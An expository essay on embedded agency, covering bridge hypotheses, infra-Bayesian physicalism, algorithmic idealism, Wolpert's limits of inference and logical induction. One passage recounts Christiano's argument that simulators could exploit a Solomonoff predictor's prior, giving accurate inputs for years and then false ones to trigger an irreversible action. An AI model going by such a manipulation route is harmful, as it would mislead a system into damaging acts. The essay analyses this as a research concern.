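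The dualist version of Cai might expect to go on seeing colours after the anvil landed, but a version with bridge hypotheses about its own body could predict how damage would affect it. Suppose this version wants as many grey tiles as possible and has learned that it sees with the left side of its body. It can work out that damage there would make its beliefs less accurate and its actions less effective, which would result in fewer grey tiles. It would therefore protect its left side even if no programmer had warned it.

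A defender of the standard model can answer part of this objection. Some programs in the universal distribution stop producing output, so one of them could simulate the robot's surroundings and stop when the simulated anvil lands. Alternatively, the robot could treat the anvil's impact as the start of endless zero reward, which would give it enough reason to step aside.

The pill is harder to deal with because AIXI plans on the assumption that it will choose all its later actions by the calculation it is using now. At best, it can represent the pill by a hypothesis that the pill disconnects its choices from its body. That hypothesis is more complicated than one in which its choices keep controlling its body, and AIXI's history before it takes the pill contains no evidence that distinguishes the two.

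A machine that can represent an anvil may still not know that the anvil would destroy it. No machine can learn this by experiment, whatever form its hypotheses take. It has to infer it from what happens to other machines, or start with a prior that makes the inference easy.

### Whether a predictor already has a bridge

The defender can extend the same reply to bridge hypotheses in general. A program that predicts Cai's inputs might simulate the whole grid, laws included, and then read off the four tiles next to the middle one. The first part of this program is a physical theory and the second part is a bridge. The universal distribution covers every program, including this one, so a predictor that uses it needs no special theory of bridges. Learning the bridge also adds only a limited amount to the predictor's total shortfall. If it takes 1,000 bits to locate the camera and translate its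 surroundings into pixels, that amount is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider this objection before proposing a theory without bridge rules. Their first reply is that the bound applies to an idealised predictor, and that a practical learner's losses can grow much faster with the length of the description. Their example is an agent that earns a reward only when it enters the right password. A four-digit password takes about 13 bits to describe and up to 10,000 attempts to find. An eight-digit password doubles the length of the description, to about 27 bits, and squares the maximum number of attempts, to 100 million.

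They also argue that the bridge defeats the purpose of a simplicity prior. Scientists prefer simple laws because they expect the world's laws to be simple. But the predictor weighs whole programs, which include the bridge, and Kosoy and Appel think the bridge probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. Before it has any data, such a predictor considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the two are about equally hard to locate.

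Kosoy and Appel write that "throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics." The towel turns every pixel black, and a predictor that works in pixels can describe that event very briefly. A hypothesis in which the laws of physics change when all pixels go black is therefore only slightly longer than ordinary physics. If it is twenty bits longer, it starts out about a million times less probable, which is still far too high a probability for something so absurd. Described in terms of particles, the same event is enormously complicated, and a physicist would never consider a law that mentioned it.

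The first towel would refute the hypothesis, so the mistake is limited. It would be more worrying if somebody exploited the prior on purpose. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains to Daniel Filan an argument that she credits to Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws could simulate our machine and write its inputs somewhere very easy to locate. The hypothesis that the machine is in their simulation would then have a much shorter bridge. If this saved a hundred bits overall, that hypothesis would start out 2^100 times as probable as the truth. The simulators could supply accurate inputs for years, so that no evidence counted against the hypothesis, and then switch to inaccurate ones when one false prediction would lead the machine to do something irreversible.

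The objection shows that a Solomonoff predictor can represent a physical world with a camera in it, and that it loses a finite amount of accuracy while learning to do so. Kosoy and Appel accept this. Their examples show that a predictor whose total error is limited can still make a disastrous error, and that the prior measures how simple things look from the camera's viewpoint. Kosoy and Appel don't show that their own theory learns faster, and they acknowledge that they have not yet proved better guarantees for it. Kosoy told Filan that a dualist agent might discover physicalism by itself if it had access to a computer that could run a short version of its own program.

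### Which processes count as the agent

A reasoner could instead describe the world from outside and then look for itself in the description. One immediate advantage is that its own existence can count as evidence. People take the theory of evolution more seriously because it explains why there are people. An agent whose model takes its existence for granted can't use that existence as evidence in this way. But a reasoner that looks for itself needs a way to recognize itself in the description.

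Caspar Oesterheld illustrates the search with five models of the world, each with a prior probability of 1/5. Two of the worlds contain no agents, a third contains no agent making a particular observation, and the last two each contain one agent that makes it. When the agent makes that observation, its credence in each of the first three worlds falls to 0, and its credence in each of the last two rises to 1/2. This is an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, provided the agent can tell which worlds contain it.

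Oesterheld then describes a case in which that is unclear. Two possible worlds each contain an agent in a room with a button. The two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button produces 1 unit of value in the first world and destroys 50 in the second. The agent deciding what to do knows that the occupant of the first world is an instance of itself. If the occupant of the second world is one too, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5. If the second occupant is merely similar, the agent can rule out the second world because it is observing something, and pressing is worth 1. The decision depends on whether the physical process in the second world counts as the agent.

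Oesterheld thinks that always giving the same outputs as the agent is not enough for a process to count. Merge sort splits a list, sorts the parts and joins them, while insertion sort puts the items into their places one at a time. Both produce the same list, but their steps are very different, and any experience that went with those steps might be too. He suspects that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical process carries out, and knows of no way to test such a claim. The coin counter with two consistent interpretation maps gives his suspicion some support.

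He also considers a way to avoid the question. An agent could pretend to be an extra, non-physical being added to every model of the world, whose choices match those of any physical agents that resemble it. It would then never rule out a world for lacking an instance of itself. But such an agent would refuse to press the button even if the second world plainly contained nothing that reasons as it does.

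### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's theory is a formal answer to the question that Oesterheld tries to avoid. Their agent knows its own program. It takes a hypothesis that describes the world from outside, works out which programs that world is running, and checks whether its own is among them. The agent can therefore calculate the connection between experience and physics from the hypothesis, so nobody has to add it separately.

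The "infra-Bayesian" half of the name refers to using a set of probability distributions instead of one. Suppose that an agent's set contains every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.7. The agent values each option by the worst case in the set, not by an average, so a ticket that pays a dollar on heads is worth 40 cents to it, and a ticket that pays a dollar on tails is worth 30 cents. Economists call this kind of uncertainty, where no single probability applies, *Knightian*.

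Kosoy and Appel had developed such agents to deal with worlds outside their hypothesis class. Kosoy gives the example of a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits do something the agent has no hypothesis about. If an ordinary Bayesian treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and they are not, the error can also prevent it from learning the pattern in the even bits. An agent whose set allows the odd bits to do anything still has the true process in its set, so it can count on doing at least as well as its worst case.

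Each hypothesis in the theory covers the results of computations as well as the physical state of the world. A *computational universe*, written γ, assigns an output to every program under consideration. In one γ the product of 7 and 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. An agent that has not done the multiplication may not know which is right. (Programs that never finish also get an output, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.) A physical state, written φ, is a whole history of the world in whatever terms the hypothesis uses. Beliefs about the two are connected. If somebody types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the number displayed depends on which γ is right.

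Take a world that consists of one lamp, which is red, green or dark. There is one program, and its output is 0 or 1. The agent has not worked out the output, but it has a hypothesis about how the lamp depends on it:

| Output of the program | Lamp is red | Lamp is green | Lamp is dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The agent has no particular credence about the output itself. Its set contains every way of dividing probability between 0 and 1.

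To find out whether this world runs the program, Kosoy and Appel apply what they call the *bridge transform*. It adds a third item, α, to each pair of γ and φ. This is the set of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If α contains only one output, the facts settle what the program does, and the program is running. If α is {0, 1}, the facts settle nothing about it, and the program is not running. A distribution over the three items belongs to the transformed hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

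1. The output γ is always one of the outputs in α.
2. Take any rule that replaces outputs with outputs. Apply it to γ in every case, discard the cases in which the new output is not in α, and then ignore α. What remains must still fit the original hypothesis.

(After some cases have been discarded, the probabilities may add up to less than 1. The theory's sets allow for this.)

The second condition expresses the idea that if the physical facts leave the output open, changing the output while keeping the facts the same should give something the agent already considered possible. Suppose the lamp is red and α is {0, 1}. Replacing 0 with 1 gives a red lamp with an output of 1, which has probability zero in the table. A red lamp therefore cannot leave the output open, and neither can a green one. If the lamp is dark, replacing 0 with 1 gives a dark lamp with an output of 1, which has probability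 0.3 in the table. So the program may be idle when the lamp is dark, and it runs with a probability of at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that the probability that a program of this kind is not running is at most the overlap between the two distributions over physical states, which is 0.3 here.

The calculation depends on having a set of distributions. Suppose the agent instead had an ordinary credence of 1/2 in each output. A dark lamp with an output of 0 and a dark lamp with an output of 1 would then each have a probability of 0.15. If a dark lamp left the output open, replacing every 0 with 1 would give a dark lamp with an output of 1 a probability of 0.30, twice what the hypothesis allows. The program would therefore have to count as running even when the lamp is dark. For an agent with ordinary credences about mathematics, nearly every program would always count as running,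 so asking what the world computes would no longer be interesting.

The agent's program takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy explains how an agent would tell whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers different things its program might do on receiving that input, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room. If a world would be the same whatever the program did on any input, the agent does not exist there and can more or less ignore it.

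This gives a definite answer to Oesterheld's question. A process counts as an instance of the agent to the extent that it reveals what the agent's program does. The test depends only on outputs, so an agent that knows two sorting programs always give the same output must regard any world that runs one as also running the other. Someone who shares Oesterheld's concern about the experience while a program runs will think this sets the concern aside without resolving it.

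It matters only whether a world runs the program on a given input, not how many times. Kosoy defends this by questioning what would count as a separate copy. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but the count is less clear if they stand side by side, and even less clear if a single machine computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

Somebody might run the agent's program on a history that never happened. If the agent counted its choices in such runs as its own, it could never trust its memory, and so it could never learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore count the agent's response to a history as its own only if the world has also run its program on every earlier stage of that history. They describe this definition as tentative.

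### Preferences about running programs

AIXI's goal depends only on the rewards in its percepts. Kosoy and Appel's agent tries to minimise a *loss*, which depends on the correct outputs of programs and on which programs the world runs. If the agent is selfish, its loss is low when the world runs its own program with pleasant inputs. If it cares about other people, its loss is low when the world runs the programs that represent them living well, whether or not it ever observes them.

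An agent that wanted paperclips would need a model of physics in which it could define a paperclip, and it would then want the world to run that model with many paperclips in it. Simulated paperclips would count as much as ordinary ones. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a loss that depended directly on physical states would bring back their original problem. Each hypothesis would need a rule for translating its quantum fields into paperclips, and that rule would have the same weaknesses as a bridge rule.

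Because of the phrase "at least 0.7", the bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that one is not. When the lamp is dark, the agent must still allow that the program might be running. Kosoy and Appel accept this because they want a more detailed description to only rule out possibilities, never add them. A description of the lamp's atoms might turn out to depend on the program's output even though the colour does not, so the coarser description has to allow for the program from the start.

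Suppose now that a loss of 10 depends on whether the program runs, and that the agent can leave the lamp connected or switch it off, in which case it is dark whatever the output. The agent judges each option by the worst case:

| What the agent wants | Bridge transform | Expected loss, lamp connected | Expected loss, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program to run | Original | 3 | 10 |
| The program not to run | Original | 10 | 10 |
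| The program not to run | Conservative | 7 | 0 |

With the original transform, an agent that wants the program to run has a good reason to leave the lamp connected. An agent that wants the program not to run expects a loss of 10 whether or not it leaves the lamp connected, because in the worst case the program runs regardless. Its preference therefore doesn't affect what it does. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the loss may as well never increase when more programs run, and they call this the *monotonicity principle*.

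This is hard to accept if one of the programs is a person in agony, because the agent cannot prefer that the program not run. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst thing that can happen to it. It must also welcome more copies of itself, however badly off they are, because only the best-off copy affects its loss. Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs", since people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing. They suggest several explanations, and the one they find most plausible is that people are imperfect physicalists. A less likely one is that an agent can never be certain what follows death, so it can rank death above the worst outcome. In a review added to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later, one of the two called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and still knew of no solution that did not require "biting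 a strange philosophical bullet".

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, proposes the "conservative" bridge transform in the last line of the table. Roughly, this transform keeps only the cases in which the physical facts leave as much open as the hypothesis permits. Under it, the program is definitely not running when the lamp is dark, so an agent that objects to the program has a reason to switch the lamp off.

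This has a drawback, which is easiest to see in a world with only one possible physical state and a program that outputs 1 or 2. If the agent has no view about the output, the conservative transform implies that the physical facts leave it open and that the program is not running. Suppose the agent then rules out 2, perhaps by a proof. Only 1 remains, so the physical facts count as settling the output, and the program counts as running. This possibility was absent before the agent narrowed its beliefs, though nothing physical need have changed. The original transform never does this.

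Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair and expected it to make learning harder in some way. Nobody has settled whether it does, since *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap.

### Starting from the observer

Markus Müller (2026) proposes to work in the opposite direction in *Algorithmic Idealism*. He asks what an agent should believe it will experience next, and tries to derive the external world from the answer. He calls the theory idealism only because it begins with a self rather than a world, and he makes no claim about consciousness.

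He introduces the question with a story about a dying patient. The patient has paid a company to scan his brain, a process that will destroy his body, and then to run a simulation of him. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that this is not a real question, because the only facts are that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later.

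Müller agrees with the doctor that no outside observer could find the answer, because the simulated person will say that he has just woken up whether the patient has survived or has died and been replaced by a copy with false memories. But the patient is about to undergo a kind of experiment, and it seems absurd to Müller that no theory should predict what the patient will experience. Müller uses the name *Restriction A* for the fact that physical theories do not always provide joint predictions for the future observations of all agents. Here the restriction applies to a single agent.

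Müller argues that filling the gap by counting copies requires an additional principle, which no physical theory contains. If the company made ten simulations of the patient, for example, it would be natural for him to give each a credence of 1/10. Müller adds that the principle fails when the company makes infinitely many copies, each differing very slightly from the one before. Cosmologists rely on the same principle when they compare the numbers of ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance.

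Müller proposes assuming that universal induction works in every situation, including private ones such as the patient's. The probability that the patient should assign to waking up then depends on how the information that makes up the patient is related to the information in the simulation. Müller claims that agents who follow this rule will typically find that their observations look as though they come from an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. One might expect this from a prior that favours short programs, because a short program can generate a long, orderly experience by computing a simple world and reading observations from one place in it. Müller uses the same sort of program that the objection to bridge hypotheses relied on to explain why there seems to be a world at all.

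In Kosoy and Appel's theory, the patient's history continues if the world goes on running his program from the point that history had reached. The program need not run in the same body or without a break. A simulation that runs it accurately therefore continues his history, and the theory leaves no further fact for him to wonder about. His history ends if every process that runs his program stops. Müller's probabilities do not depend on a physical process in this way, and he infers that shutting down a simulation does not in general end the lives of those inside it. Bensinger thought a machine that expects its experience to survive an anvil was mistaken, but Müller's theory implies that something close to this expectation can be right for the inhabitants of a simulation.

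They also differ over whether observers share a world. Müller cites a quantum thought experiment with four observers, two of whom are measured by the other two. If quantum theory's predictions hold there, a single probability distribution can cover what all four observe only if we give up either a principle of locality or the assumption that the choice of measurements is independent of what is measured. He takes this to support the view that a shared objective world is only an approximation.

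Kosoy keeps the single world. In the approach to quantum mechanics that she described to Filan, every measurable quantity has a value, and each separately follows the usual quantum probabilities, but the correlations between them are subject to Knightian uncertainty. She accepts that this approach is not local, which is one of the options the theorem leaves open. The thought experiment therefore doesn't decide between the two theories. She called this work very preliminary, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops it, describes the underlying framework as "still somewhat tentative".

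Müller recognises that nobody else could check what happens to the patient. He argues that a single theory should cover both public and private observations, so that its success with public ones supports what it implies about private ones. This support is weaker than it seems, because someone who thinks the simulated patient is merely a copy can use universal induction for every public experiment and make the same predictions as Müller.

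Algorithmic idealism also appears to have the towel problem. It measures simplicity from the observer's side, where "all pixels are black" is a short description and mentioning it makes a law only slightly longer. Kosoy and Appel can call this a fault in the prior, because such a law is extremely complicated when written in terms of particles. Müller cannot give that reason, because his theory has to explain particles in terms of the observer's experience.

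## Forecasting a world larger than the forecaster

Müller's observers and Kosoy and Appel's agent can consider complete descriptions of worlds, however much memory and time this takes. A real forecaster has a fixed amount of both, less than the world that contains it. This limits both what it can know about the world's present state and how well its credences can follow the laws of probability.

### What counting states rules out

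If a forecaster's memory holds n bits, it can be in 2^n states. A world made up of this memory and one further bit, such as a lamp that is on or off, can be in 2^(n+1) states. With eight bits, the memory has 256 states and the world has 512. If every combination of memory and lamp can occur, each memory state can occur with the lamp either on or off. The forecaster therefore cannot *track* the world, which would require a different memory state for every state of the world.

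It matters that every combination can occur. If a wire keeps one memory bit equal to the lamp, half of the 512 combinations never occur, and the state of the memory determines the state of the world. But that bit can no longer store anything else. If more lamps vary freely than the memory has bits, no wiring can make the memory determine the state of the world. With eight bits of memory and twenty lamps, each state of the memory has to stand for 4,096 states of the lamps on average.

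Using credences instead of certainties does not get round the count. A memory of n bits can hold at most 2^n different sets of credences, and a table with one credence for each state of the twenty lamps would have more than a million entries. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey that deals with this problem, contains the same idea without the numbers: "An agent can't fit inside its own head." (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

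One can object that a part may contain a complete description of the whole. Consider this instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A computer program can print its own complete text. It stores a copy of its instructions as data and prints that data twice, once as the instructions and once as the stored copy. A whole world can also have a description short enough to fit inside it. If a million cells all follow one simple rule and all but one of them start out blank, a few lines describe everything that will ever happen there. A computer built out of some of those cells would have room for those lines, even though they also describe the computer.

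The objection is correct about descriptions of laws, but the counting argument is about tracking states. The text of a self-printing program stays fixed while its memory changes at every step, and the text doesn't record which step the program has reached. Similarly, a forecaster that knows the rule for the cells still has to calculate their state tomorrow. If it follows the rule step by step, it has to simulate its own machine running the simulation, and it cannot finish the calculation before tomorrow arrives unless it finds a shortcut.

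MIRI grants that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. So Emmy may be able to store a hypothesis that generates every detail of her world, even though she can't store a record of all those details.

### Wolpert's inference devices

More memory would not remove every limit, because the forecaster would still be part of its world. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives several limits from that fact alone. They hold under any laws of physics, and even for a machine that could compute things no ordinary computer can.

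Wolpert starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on this set. The *setup* function gives the device's configuration in each history, including its data, its program and the question it must answer. The *conclusion* function gives its final answer, yes or no, and each answer must occur in at least one history. A weather computer and the meteorologist who programs it and reads its screen together form an inference device. Time is not part of the definition, so a camera with its user and a diary with its reader are also inference devices.

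A device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer about whether the quantity has that value. A setup guarantees a correct answer if the answer is correct in every history in which the device has that setup. To infer tomorrow's weather, for example, the meteorologist needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it rain?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it stay dry?"

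Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer something. The simplest example is whether the device will answer no, because either answer, yes or no, would be wrong.

A computer can be bound to mispredict even when the question doesn't mention it. Suppose that a computer in a deterministic universe will display a yes-or-no prediction at noon. Each possible state of the universe at noon in which the display shows yes will evolve, under the laws of physics, into a particular state by midnight. The computer is asked whether the universe at midnight will be outside the set of those midnight states. This is a question about where particles will be at midnight, but the computer will get it wrong. Giving it more time doesn't help, and neither does loading the correct answer into its memory in advance, because whichever answer it displays makes the opposite answer true. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon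 Laplace was, "in a limited sense", wrong to hold that someone with complete knowledge of the present could predict the future of a clockwork universe without error.

He also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose two distinguishable forecasters, Ann and Bea, could. Ann would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Bea say yes?", so in that setup her answer always matches Bea's. Bea would have a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Ann say no?", so in that setup her answer is always the opposite of Ann's. Since the two setups are compatible, some possible history contains both, and in it Ann and Bea would have to give answers that are both the same and opposite.

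One device can still infer the other. In Wolpert's example, a grid holds pairs of particles, one purple and one yellow, and each particle can spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the choice of a row, the yellow device's is the choice of a column, and each device's conclusion is the spin of its own particle where the row and column meet. Suppose the two spins in each pair match all along one row and are opposite all along another. The purple device can then answer both questions about the yellow one by choosing the right row. But every column crosses both of those rows, so no column guarantees the yellow device a correct answer to either question.

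Three devices can infer one another in a circle even when every two of them are distinguishable, as long as some combinations of all three setups are impossible. In *strong inference*, one device can force another into any setup and guarantee a correct answer about the result, similar to one computer emulating another. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the theorem that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. A universe can therefore contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others, a result that Wolpert jokingly suggests calling the "monotheism theorem".

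If the devices can make mistakes, the accuracy of one limits the accuracy of the other. Suppose each device has two setups and all four combinations are equally likely. A device's accuracy, averaged over the two questions it might face, is 1 if it is always right about the other's answer and 0 if it does no better than guessing. Wolpert shows that the product of the two accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can reach 1/2 at once, which means being right 75 per cent of the time. Each device is then certain to be right on one of its questions and can only guess on the other.

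### What the theorems leave open

These limits do not make any fact unpredictable in itself. Wolpert also proves that for every quantity there is a possible device that infers it, so a question that one computer cannot answer may be easy for another. He adds that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people want to predict particular things, not everything. For example, the limits do not affect a meteorologist's forecast of tomorrow's rain as long as the rain does not depend on her forecast.

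The theorems also depend on a demanding definition of inference. Two signal lights on the same circuit are always on together or off together, so you can tell the state of one from the other. On Wolpert's definition, though, neither infers the other, because neither has a setup in which it lights up when the other is off. He argues that someone who has really observed a thing can answer any yes-or-no question about it, including negative ones, and acknowledges that many of his results depend on this "seemingly innocuous requirement". Someone who thinks a reliable match is enough for prediction can accept the theorems and still deny that they rule out mutual prediction.

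Finally, Wolpert's devices answer only yes or no, and he leaves devices that report probabilities to later work. Such a device may, like Alice, have a stable answer when yes and no would both be wrong.

### Two problems for credences

If a forecaster has room only for simplified hypotheses, all of them may be false, in which case its prior lacks a grain of truth. When the coin counter is read as allowing only two biased coins, each extra head triples the odds on the coin that favours heads. If the coin is actually fair, heads will sometimes lead by ten, making these odds 59,049 to 1. Later tails will lead by ten, and the odds will be just as extreme in the other direction. These swings go on forever. MIRI lists other failures that can occur without a grain of truth, including badly calibrated probabilities, arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and mistakes about what causes what.

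The other problem affects a forecaster that does have the true hypothesis, stored as a short program whose consequences it has not worked out. It cannot apply Bayes' rule unless it can calculate how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. It has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows. Amy was in this position when she had not yet worked out the last digit of a large prime.

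Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950.

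A forecaster could start with a prior over mathematical statements and update it by Bayes' rule on each new proof. According to MIRI, this can make credences swing wildly instead of approaching sensible values. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with everything a rich enough set of axioms implies. A computable prior over mathematics therefore contains no correct hypothesis.

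A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that someone who violates them is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. Avoiding every Dutch book is impossible for anyone with limited time to think, because a bookmaker who has computed the 87,653rd digit of π can take money from anyone who has not. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker standard, which protects only against bookmakers who also have limited time to think.

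### The logical induction criterion

The reasoner's credences are prices in a market. On day n, every sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, like the tickets in the betting definition of credence. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to have good prices for sentences long before the process proves or refutes them.

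A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy sets how many shares in each sentence to buy or sell, given that day's prices and all earlier ones. The trader must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price never turns a large purchase into a large sale.

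To measure a trader's success before the truth is known, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each labelling gives a value to the trader's holdings. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

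Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 by then, which is the most it could have lost. From then on it makes a guaranteed profit of 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true, but do not settle which. Ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process publishes that at least one is true, these shares are worth at least $10 on every remaining labelling.

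The same kind of reasoning shows that a logical inductor's credences converge. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy each time it was low and sell each time it was high, making at least 20 cents every time with limited risk. A logical inductor leaves no such opportunity, so the price of each sentence converges. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar trades to prove that the limiting prices obey all the laws of probability.

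The limiting price of any sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove is also strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence sank towards zero, a trader with one dollar could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents when the price had halved, and so on, collecting any number of shares without spending more than the dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting prices perform at least as well as Solomonoff's universal distribution, up to a constant factor, so a logical inductor can learn from observations too.

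### Pricing the far-off digits of π

The guarantees are easiest to see with digits of π that nobody will compute for a very long time. Let claim n be the claim that the A(n, n)th digit of π after the decimal point is 7, where A is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function. Claims 1, 2 and 3 concern the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits, which are 1, 6 and 5. Claim 4 concerns a digit whose position nobody could write out in full. Each claim is easy to state, so traders can bet on claim n on day n, but the deductive process may take vastly longer to settle it.

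Suppose the market kept pricing claim n at 30 cents on day n. A trader could sell shares in one claim, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then sell shares in the newest claim. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader receives 30 cents per share every time and pays out a dollar one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. To limit its risk, it sells only enough shares to lose 10 per cent of its capital if the digit is a 7, which means it gains about 4.3 per cent if the digit is anything else. On average its capital doubles about every 25 bets, and it can never lose more than it started with.

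A logical inductor cannot keep pricing the claims at 30 cents, because that trader would exploit the market. If it kept pricing them at 4 cents, a trader could profit by buying. As n grows, the price of claim n on day n must approach 10 cents. After the deductive process settles a claim, its price goes to $0 or $1.

This argument assumes that the digits are unpredictable in the sense that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite series of the claims in which 7s turn up more or less often than one time in ten. Nobody has proved this about π. If such a method exists, some trader uses it, and the market's prices will have to reflect it.

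Another guarantee holds without the assumption. For each position there are ten claims, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and exactly one is true. If their prices added up to $1.20, a trader could sell one share in each for that total and later pay out exactly $1. The ten prices must therefore eventually add up to nearly $1, long before anyone knows which claim is true.

When a series of claims is provable and efficiently generated, the market's prices for them approach $1. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists, and take longer to run as the input grows. For large enough n, the market will price the claim "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" near $1 by day n, even if the program would need centuries to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved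 results to start trusting the next ones.

Sensible probabilities can still appear biased when checked against outcomes. Suppose that claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that a different far-off digit of π decides each block. All the claims in a block are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. Before the digit is known, 1/2 is the right probability for every claim in the block. But each new block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so the great majority of claims so far will be true after a true block and false after a false one. Garrabrant and colleagues can rule out a lasting bias only for selections of claims that leave enough time to learn each outcome before assigning a probability to the next claim.

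### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute prices that no trader can exploit. It was not obvious that such prices existed, because traders respond to the prices and the prices have to account for those responses.

In an example with one sentence and two traders, one trader orders 3 × (0.10 − p) shares at a price of p and the other orders 0.50 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is 0.8 − 4p. An adjustment rule adds this combined order to the price and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The rule leaves a price of 0.20 unchanged, because at that price one trader sells 0.3 shares and the other buys 0.3. Repeating the adjustment would not reach this price. Starting from 0, the price would jump to 0.8, back to 0, and so on, much as Alice's credence did.

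With many sentences, a list of prices is a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. The adjustment is continuous because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point, for each sentence, the traders' combined order is zero, or they are buying at $1, or they are selling at $0, so they cannot make a profit. This is also why the market can price sentences that refer to its own prices, including paradoxical ones.

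The exact prices may not be fractions a computer can write down, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined order cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Over all days, these gains add up to at most a dollar.

The algorithm also has to handle infinitely many traders. It first gives each trader a budget, reducing or cancelling orders that could lose more than the budget allows. It then combines the traders into one large trader, including more of them each day. Garrabrant and colleagues construct the combination so that it would exploit any market that a single efficient trader could exploit. Since the combination can never gain more than a dollar, no efficient trader exploits the market.

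The budgets matter in the example with two traders. If the sentences are claims that far-off digits of π are 7s, the trader that values them at 50 cents pays 20 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average. Eventually it can't afford any more losses, and the price moves to 10 cents, where the other trader neither buys nor sells.

### Limits and later work

These guarantees hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that one could take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor. The price of claim n on day n will eventually stay within a cent of 10 cents, but the theorem doesn't give a date, so it guarantees nothing about the price of any particular claim on any particular day.

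The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It must simulate more and more traders and search by brute force for prices that defeat them all, and it cannot prioritise questions. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantee, like that of Solomonoff's predictor, compares a large reasoner with smaller rivals, since the algorithm does much more computation than any one of its traders. But it is computable, which Solomonoff's predictor is not, and it can have sensible credences about calculations it has not yet had time to carry out, including those that will set its own later prices.

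No computable method can meet every reasonable demand on a forecaster. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that, as a reasoner sees more and more instances of a true generalisation about numbers, its credence in the generalisation should approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up this demand because no computable method can meet it and also be logically consistent in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies limits of this kind for computable inductive logics.

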